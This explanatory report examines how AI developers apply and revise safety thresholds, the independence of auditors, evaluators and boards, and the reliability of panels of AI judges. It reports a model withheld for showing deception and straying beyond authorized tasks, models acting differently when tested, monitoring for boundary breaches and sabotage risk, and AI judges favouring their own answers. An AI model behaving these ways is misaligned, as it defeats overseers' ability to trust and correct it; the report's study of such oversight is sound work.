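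A developer can also revise a commitment before it takes effect. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard that would apply to its next tier of models. The standard already excluded attacks by the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment excluded other sophisticated insiders as well. Eight days later Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the company's motive is unknown, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

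The February 2026 revision went much further. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. In April, Anthropic added that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Because pausing is now optional, outsiders no longer have a commitment to pause that they can check the company against.

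A serious argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may let rivals with weaker safeguards take the lead. OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting shared rules. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it as its models became more capable, and the promise was written for those circumstances.

The next revision was to Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers help with known weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded the higher threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September, treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic ruled that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more powerful model, had not crossed the higher one.

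The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that ruling in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. An outsider's agreement is some evidence that Anthropic judged the model fairly, but it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 would also have stayed below the threshold as worded before May. Anthropic could answer that question by publishing a ruling under both versions whenever it changes a threshold shortly before applying it.

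A developer can change its capability thresholds without anyone else's consent, because the people the thresholds protect have no contract with it. In the swap market, when ISDA rewrote the definition of default in 2019, the new definition applied to an existing contract only if both sides agreed. A developer could approximate this rule by judging each model under the thresholds in force when its training began.

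Weak testing is another way to stay below a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This can matter a great deal. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of:

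1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

A developer that allowed a model only one attempt at each task would report weaker capabilities than a determined user could get by trying repeatedly and recognizing a correct answer. Anthropic disclosed gaps in its testing, but thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Weak testing has happened, but no public evidence shows that a developer did it on purpose.

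The timing of tests gives developers similar room to influence results. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests draw out less of a model's ability. That concern is reasonable, but capabilities now change quickly between tests. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Hypothetically, a developer could also test a model just before a round of training that it expected to raise the score.

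### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks contain a second trigger, which relaxes the developer's duties. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

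OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's system was high-risk and whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. It would gain from finding that the system was high-risk and lacked comparable safeguards, because lighter requirements would save it money and time. A protection buyer on a swap committee similarly gains from finding that a default has occurred. When OpenAI assesses its own models, however, it gains from finding that they are not high-risk.

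A developer could also help bring about the trigger. Suppose two companies are preparing similar models, and one announces an early release date. The other skips part of its safety work to keep up and ships first. The company that announced the early date can then cite its rival's weak safeguards as grounds for relaxing its own. This would not require a secret deal like the one between GSO and Codere, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition.

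The clause is documented, but there is no documented case of its being used this way, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under it. The promise to remain more protective than the rival would limit how far standards could fall, but the least careful developer would still set the level that everyone else had to beat.

### When developers restricted themselves

Some decisions went against the developer's financial interest. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it was applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold.

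The Astra case imposed a heavier burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well) on the latest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Both the threshold and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contributed to these decisions.

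In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

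This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a product, but weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives its customers. A capability threshold restricts a model for being good at something, which is usually what the developer is selling. The 2025 precautions and the August pause are therefore better evidence that developers sometimes rule against their own interests. We can't tell from these cases how often a developer had a similar doubt and decided the other way, since companies have little reason to publicize those decisions.

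### Perplexity as a common limit

The proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) would replace some of this discretion with a number that several developers share. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

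A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity = e^Loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Both figures fall as prediction improves. Developers calculate them after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge body of text.

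Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He regards better prediction as the main source of new abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his forecast that further "transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to current systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

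A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because loss reflects gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computing power would miss. Much recent progress seems to come from such gains, according to a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI's proposal still lacks most of what a working trigger needs. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

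The number is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −910 for each. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their losses are 0.70 and 0.57, and the second appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the developers would still need a common test passage that none of their models had seen in training.

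Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several older OpenAI models with a combined score for their abilities after all training:

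| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning.

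Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it trains a model to raise the loss without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. This would be an engineered event, like Hovnanian's planned missed payment. The close relationship between loss and ability in past models is weak evidence that the measure would remain reliable, because developers produced those figures when they wanted the loss to be as low as possible, and a limit would give them a reason to want it higher.

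Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the GPT-4.5 comparison uses OpenAI's models and does not depend on trusting Anthropic's motives.

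Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game several measures at once. But evaluators increasingly struggle to measure these kinds of ability. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that models usually matched or beat the people it tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Once most models beat the human comparison group, the comparison no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. Building a harder test takes time, since a single human attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

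### A score, a test of cause, or a presumption

A fixed score gives the adjudicator the least room to act on self-interest. If the limit is a loss of 0.70 and the model scores 0.68, the developer has crossed it, whatever its reviewers would prefer. But a developer can plan around a known number, as GSO and Hovnanian did.

The swap market responded by adding a test of cause. In the AI equivalent, a reviewer would examine why a model scored below the threshold, looking for signs that the developer had engineered the result. These might include test methods weaker than those ordinary users use, a threshold reworded shortly before the ruling, or a change of training method that raised the loss and served no other purpose. Such a test could catch manoeuvres that a fixed score misses, but it would require the developer to judge its own motives unless somebody outside the company had access to its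 emails and test records.

A third option is to assume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof, and it changes what weak testing is worth. Suppose the required safeguards cost $50 million, and a thorough test has a 60% chance of showing that the model has crossed. A weak test always leaves the answer unclear. The developer's expected costs, before paying for the test, are:

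| If the answer is unclear | Thorough test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards required | $30 million | $0 |
| Safeguards required | $30 million | $50 million |

Without the presumption, the developer saves $30 million by testing badly. With it, thorough testing saves $20 million, so the developer has a reason to spend up to that amount on better tests.

The 2019 swap amendment also contains a presumption, but it often puts the burden of proof on protection sellers, who may lack the evidence. A presumption suits an AI threshold better because the developer has the model and the test results. OpenAI applied this approach to Astra when it acted because it had not ruled out the Critical threshold, and Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.

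Someone still has to decide whether the developer has shown that its model has not crossed a capability threshold. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the 2024 version, one participant objected that the chief executive would make this decision despite having a strong incentive to release the model. Another replied that the chief executive would only accept or reject a report arguing that the model had not crossed the threshold. The need for evidence in the report does constrain the decision, but a chief executive who wants to release the model may accept weak evidence. The developer would also gain more from a falsely low score, because a convincing low score would be its only way to avoid the safeguards.

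The presumption becomes more burdensome as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If no developer can rule it out, every new model will count as having crossed the threshold. If crossing it triggered a consequence as severe as a halt, whoever judges the evidence would face great pressure.

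Developers can more easily act on an unclear result when the required response is less burdensome. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff when a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Similarly, Anthropic did not treat Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, much as its policy would have required for a model that had crossed it.

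## Boards, auditors and expert panels that oversee AI developers

Several kinds of outside and semi-independent bodies now check what AI developers say about their own models. A body's freedom to disagree with a developer depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who can remove it, what it may see, and whether its rulings bind the developer.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent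 board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to have an external auditor, an internal team and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee is softer because the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

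A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and it writes those standards itself. The audit has no completion deadline. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditor's job is also narrower than deciding whether a model has crossed a tripwire, because a company's controls can work as designed while its managers wrongly decide that a model is below a threshold.

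Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026) points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Schellman would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but readers can easily confirm these omissions in the two-page accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible audit market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. In Gujarat, for example, plants paid less for an ordinary audit than the measurements cost.

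US financial auditing had similar gaps until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron the year before and $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which offers a yardstick for the accord:

| Safeguard | Audits of US listed companies | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
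| Who hires the auditor | A board committee of independent directors | The company |
| Who receives the findings | The same committee | An independent board committee |
| Selling other services to the client | The law bans many of them | No rule |
| Rotation | The lead partner leaves the audit after five years | No rule |
| Checks on the auditor | A public oversight board inspects audit firms | No rule |

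The accord's main safeguard against conflicts of interest is that auditors can report bad findings to the board, even if managers want to suppress them. Desai would add minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent reviews of audit quality. None of these measures would stop a developer from replacing an auditor it found too strict.

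### Evaluators who depend on access

METR, a nonprofit, relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The UK AI Security Institute is a publicly funded part of the British government. Both still need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and neither can block the release.

For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published. METR disclosed this condition so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't know what the report would have contained without it.

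Relying on a developer for access can influence an evaluator much as relying on it for fees can. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report, the developer might give it less time with the next model, or none. The evaluator could refuse restrictive terms, but then the public would learn even less. An evaluator with a legal right to test would not face this choice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

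The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public does not know what information the researchers shared or what OpenAI's agreements with METR allowed. The researchers might have shared trade secrets that METR had no need to see, or facts it needed to judge a model properly. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding a danger from METR.

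It is better evidence of a weakness in the arrangement. A developer can decide after a conversation that an employee shared too much, and the employee faces the consequences of misjudging the limit. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, a cautious colleague now has a reason to tell METR less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

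A written agreement could reduce uncertainty about what staff may tell an evaluator. It could list the kinds of information they may share and name someone outside the management chain who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The swap committees have a related problem with confidential loan documents, but they at least have published rules on what evidence they can use.

### Trustees and board committees

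The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors and can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, so they could eventually replace directors who kept accepting bad rulings. But a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even one that the company's rules would allow. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025.

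That separation is useful, but the foundation also owned about 26% of the company after its October 2025 restructuring, which valued the company at about $500 billion. A delay that cut that value by 1% would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion. The directors would not have lost that money personally, but they would have had less to spend on the foundation's charitable work, which is also part of their job.

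A board with the legal right to fire a chief executive may also be unable to enforce that decision if staff and investors oppose it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

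### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act separates the experts who raise a concern from the authority that acts on it. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for a scientific panel. They must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, must publicly declare their interests, and may not take instructions from anyone on their panel work.

The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if it thinks a model meets the conditions for stricter regulation. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the panel can point to capabilities that this figure doesn't measure. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, order changes and impose fines.

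An alert doesn't bind the Commission, which could ignore it for political reasons, such as avoiding a trade dispute. But the experts work for a body that can force a developer to hand over evidence, which METR cannot do.

| Body | Who appoints it | Where its money comes from | What it may see | Can it bind the developer? | Who can remove or bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord auditor | The developer | The developer | What its contract allows | No | The developer |
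| METR | Its own board | Donors | What the developer shares | No | The developer, by ending access |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | What the developer shares | No | The government, or the developer by ending access |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Trustees own no shares | Risk Reports and outside reviews of them | Indirectly, by electing directors | A large supermajority of shareholders |
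| OpenAI's committee | The foundation's board | The foundation is a major shareholder | Information from inside the company | Yes | The foundation's board |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | Public funds | Evidence the Commission can demand | Only through the Commission | The Commission |

The body with a direct veto has the closest ties to the company it oversees. METR and the British institute have looser ties to the companies and can only advise. Outside the EU, developers have mostly given outsiders information or authority, but not both.

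### The contract that turned on artificial general intelligence

The closest AI counterpart to a credit event was a clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

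The clause had all the parts of a credit default swap. The trigger was the arrival of AGI, the consequence was that Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology, and the adjudicator was OpenAI's board. OpenAI was like a protection buyer with the only vote on whether a company had defaulted, because it would have kept its most valuable models for itself if its board had declared that AGI had arrived.

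OpenAI had a respectable reason for this design. Its nonprofit board was supposed to serve humanity, and the clause was meant to keep a very powerful technology out of an investor's exclusive control. But the same ruling would also have been worth a great deal of money to the company, and the definition was open to interpretation. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wages paid. The board's choice among these readings could determine whether a system that can do office work but not construction qualifies.

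The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits more easily than intelligence, but profits also depend on prices, competition and how fast a company chooses to expand. OpenAI could therefore meet the definition without improving its models' abilities, or build an extremely capable model and still not meet it.

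On 28 October 2025, the companies announced new terms. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The companies also reduced what depended on the answer:

| Microsoft's right | Under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Use of confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first |
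| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI |

The revenue share still gave both companies a large stake in the panel's ruling. Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it. Verification one year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

The announcement did not say who would choose the experts, who would pay them, what they could inspect or whether anyone could appeal. The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had made, so it could stop OpenAI from announcing AGI too early but not from staying silent. That protected Microsoft, which had no reason to want a declaration, but it would not be enough for a safety threshold, where the public's main worry is a developer that fails to announce what its model can do.

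In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, subject to a cap on the total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so a declaration of AGI no longer ends them. Microsoft's licence to models and products, which runs until 2032, is no longer exclusive. The companies did not mention the expert panel in their summary, so it is unclear whether the panel keeps any role concerning research methods.

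The companies resolved most of the conflict by making less depend on the ruling. Parties to a commercial contract can do this by replacing an uncertain event with a date. This approach only partly works for a safety commitment, because its purpose is to make safeguards depend on what a model can do. A developer could still remove some unnecessary stakes, for example by not tying staff bonuses to a release date that an adverse ruling would delay.

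### Industry experts or outsiders

People who have built frontier models know which prompts, tools and extra training might bring out a hidden ability. They may also know about unreleased systems and can start work without months of preparation. Speed matters more as models improve, because a panel that took six months to decide might be ruling on a model the developer had already replaced.

The same people often have a stake in the answer. They may own shares in a developer, hope to work for one, or run a firm that needs its business. Suppose an audit firm earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an unfavourable report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, the report costs the firm:

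0.4 × 5 × $4 million = $8 million

A single fixed term with no renewal would remove that loss, although each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. An auditor might still hope for a job with the developer, so the contract would also need a waiting period before the auditor could take one.

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest that are not financial. They often come from the same university departments and employers as developers, and may share their assumptions about which risks are serious. Excluding everyone with industry ties would avoid some of these conflicts, but would also exclude many of the people most likely to notice that a test was too easy.

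It is probably better for experts with disclosed ties to run the tests and for people without a stake to make the ruling, as the review of the swap committees proposed to do by adding independent members. The objection that a lay panel would defer to the experts is stronger here than in the swap market, because a retired judge can read a bond contract without help but can't tell from a test score whether the testers tried hard enough. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and the panel could examine the cases where the two teams disagreed.

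### Competitors who rule on one another

Developers could instead set up a joint body, much as banks and funds did for swaps. The signers of the White House Accord took a small step in this direction when they agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Mascellino reports. Under OpenAI's proposal for common limits on capability, someone would have to rule on whether a developer had reached a limit.

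A joint AI body would rule on its members' own products, whereas a swap committee mostly rules on borrowers that are not its members. Each member would gain whenever the body delayed a rival's model, but it would also want lenient standards because its own models would have to meet them. Members could also trade favours by approving each other's models.

Such a body could also break competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to release a product looks very much like one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver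 for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

Competitors who agree to limit competition cannot rely on good intentions alone as a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

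Standard-setting has more protection from antitrust liability, provided the process is fair. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipes, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to shield the scheme's leader from antitrust liability. It accepted that private standards can benefit the public, but only if the association's procedures prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the result. Independent members and rules on conflicts of interest would therefore help protect a joint AI body legally as well as improve its rulings.

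Supporters of cooperation can also point to tools milder than a waiver. US law already limits the damages that registered standards organizations can face, and companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI safety work needs an exemption. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could make it easier to share test methods and incident reports, which doesn't restrict anyone's output, but it would help less with an agreement to halt training.

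If a waiver let companies meet to discuss when a model is safe to release, they could use the meetings to coordinate launch dates or keep out a smaller rival. A narrow waiver could limit the meetings to named topics and require a government official to attend.

A panel with no members from competing developers would remove the conflict of interest from its rulings, but part of the legal problem would remain. If six companies promise one another to obey the panel when it orders a halt, that promise is still an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell. A law requiring each company to obey would make the promise unnecessary.

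## Panels of AI judges: shared errors, favouritism and voting rules

An oversight body could also let AI models make the ruling. AI judges, which grade or rule on the output of people or other models, already do much of the routine grading in AI development because there are too many answers for people to read. They own no shares in a developer and have no prospect of a job at one. But the judges on a panel can all make the same mistake, and many favour answers from models like themselves.

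### How a panel reaches a ruling

Suppose five AI judges have to decide whether a new model has crossed a tripwire for help with biological weapons. The organiser gives each judge the same file, containing the wording of the threshold, the test results and the developer's argument. Each judge rules separately and writes down its reasons. A program combines the votes under a rule fixed in advance and passes some cases to a person. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-judge version in which the majority wins, with a unanimous verdict counted as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence.

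Unlike a member of a swap committee, an AI judge earns nothing from its vote, though its maker has a financial stake in the result. The judge has a conflict of interest when it grades output from itself, a related model or a competitor of its maker. Its training shapes what it scores as a good answer, so it can favour one side without anyone intending it.

### Independent errors and shared errors

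Suppose each of the five judges is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 94%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick three or four judges out of five.

Now suppose that half the time all five in effect share one judgement, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule from the same texts. In those cases the panel is no better than one judge:

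(0.5 × 94%) + (0.5 × 80%) = 87%

An 80% supermajority, the threshold the swap committees use, requires four votes out of five. If neither answer gets four, the case goes to a person.

| Judges' errors | Voting rule | Right ruling | Wrong ruling | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Majority | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Independent | 80% supermajority | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| Shared half the time | Majority | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0% |
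| Shared half the time | 80% supermajority | 76.9% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

When the judges are independent, the supermajority rule almost eliminates wrong rulings, but it refers a quarter of the cases to a person. It is much less effective against shared errors, because five judges who make the same mistake easily reach 80% agreement. Almost all of the wrong rulings in the last row are unanimous, so that person never sees them.

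Statisticians summarize the overlap as a number of effective votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then:

Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the example ρ is 0.5, so the five judges are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent votes. A hundred such judges would still be equivalent to slightly less than two. This figure measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not directly predict how often the majority will be right.

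### How much real judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on reading questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine judges were worth 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges.

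Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the same calculation for human readers gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so ambiguity alone does not explain the result.

More accurate judges can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet on a general test their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three of them worth 1.4 votes. The table compares panels on that test and on one about safety:

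| Panel | General test: average judge | General test: majority | Safety test: average judge | Safety test: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| Those six and five weaker open-weight models | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

On the safety test, the majority vote of the three strongest judges did worse than those judges did individually, on average. Adding weaker models helped because their mistakes had little in common with those of the leading models. The test had only 300 cases, so the gap between 68.0% and 71.3% amounts to about ten rulings. Still, the result is a reason not to fill a panel with the top model from each company and assume that their errors will cancel out.

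Using judges from different companies seems to help on some tasks but not others. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges that forecast the results of product experiments agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the actual results.

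It is therefore unclear whether a panel beats a single good judge. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of small, varied models outperformed one large judge, but Kohli points out that they compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, beat every one of its members.

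Kohli's comparison also makes the single judge look better than it would be in practice, because an organiser without an answer key cannot tell in advance which judge will be best. A panel at least protects against picking a bad one.

### Favouritism towards familiar answers

A judge that always ranks its own answers first may write the best answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown without names and in random order. On average, a judge put its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

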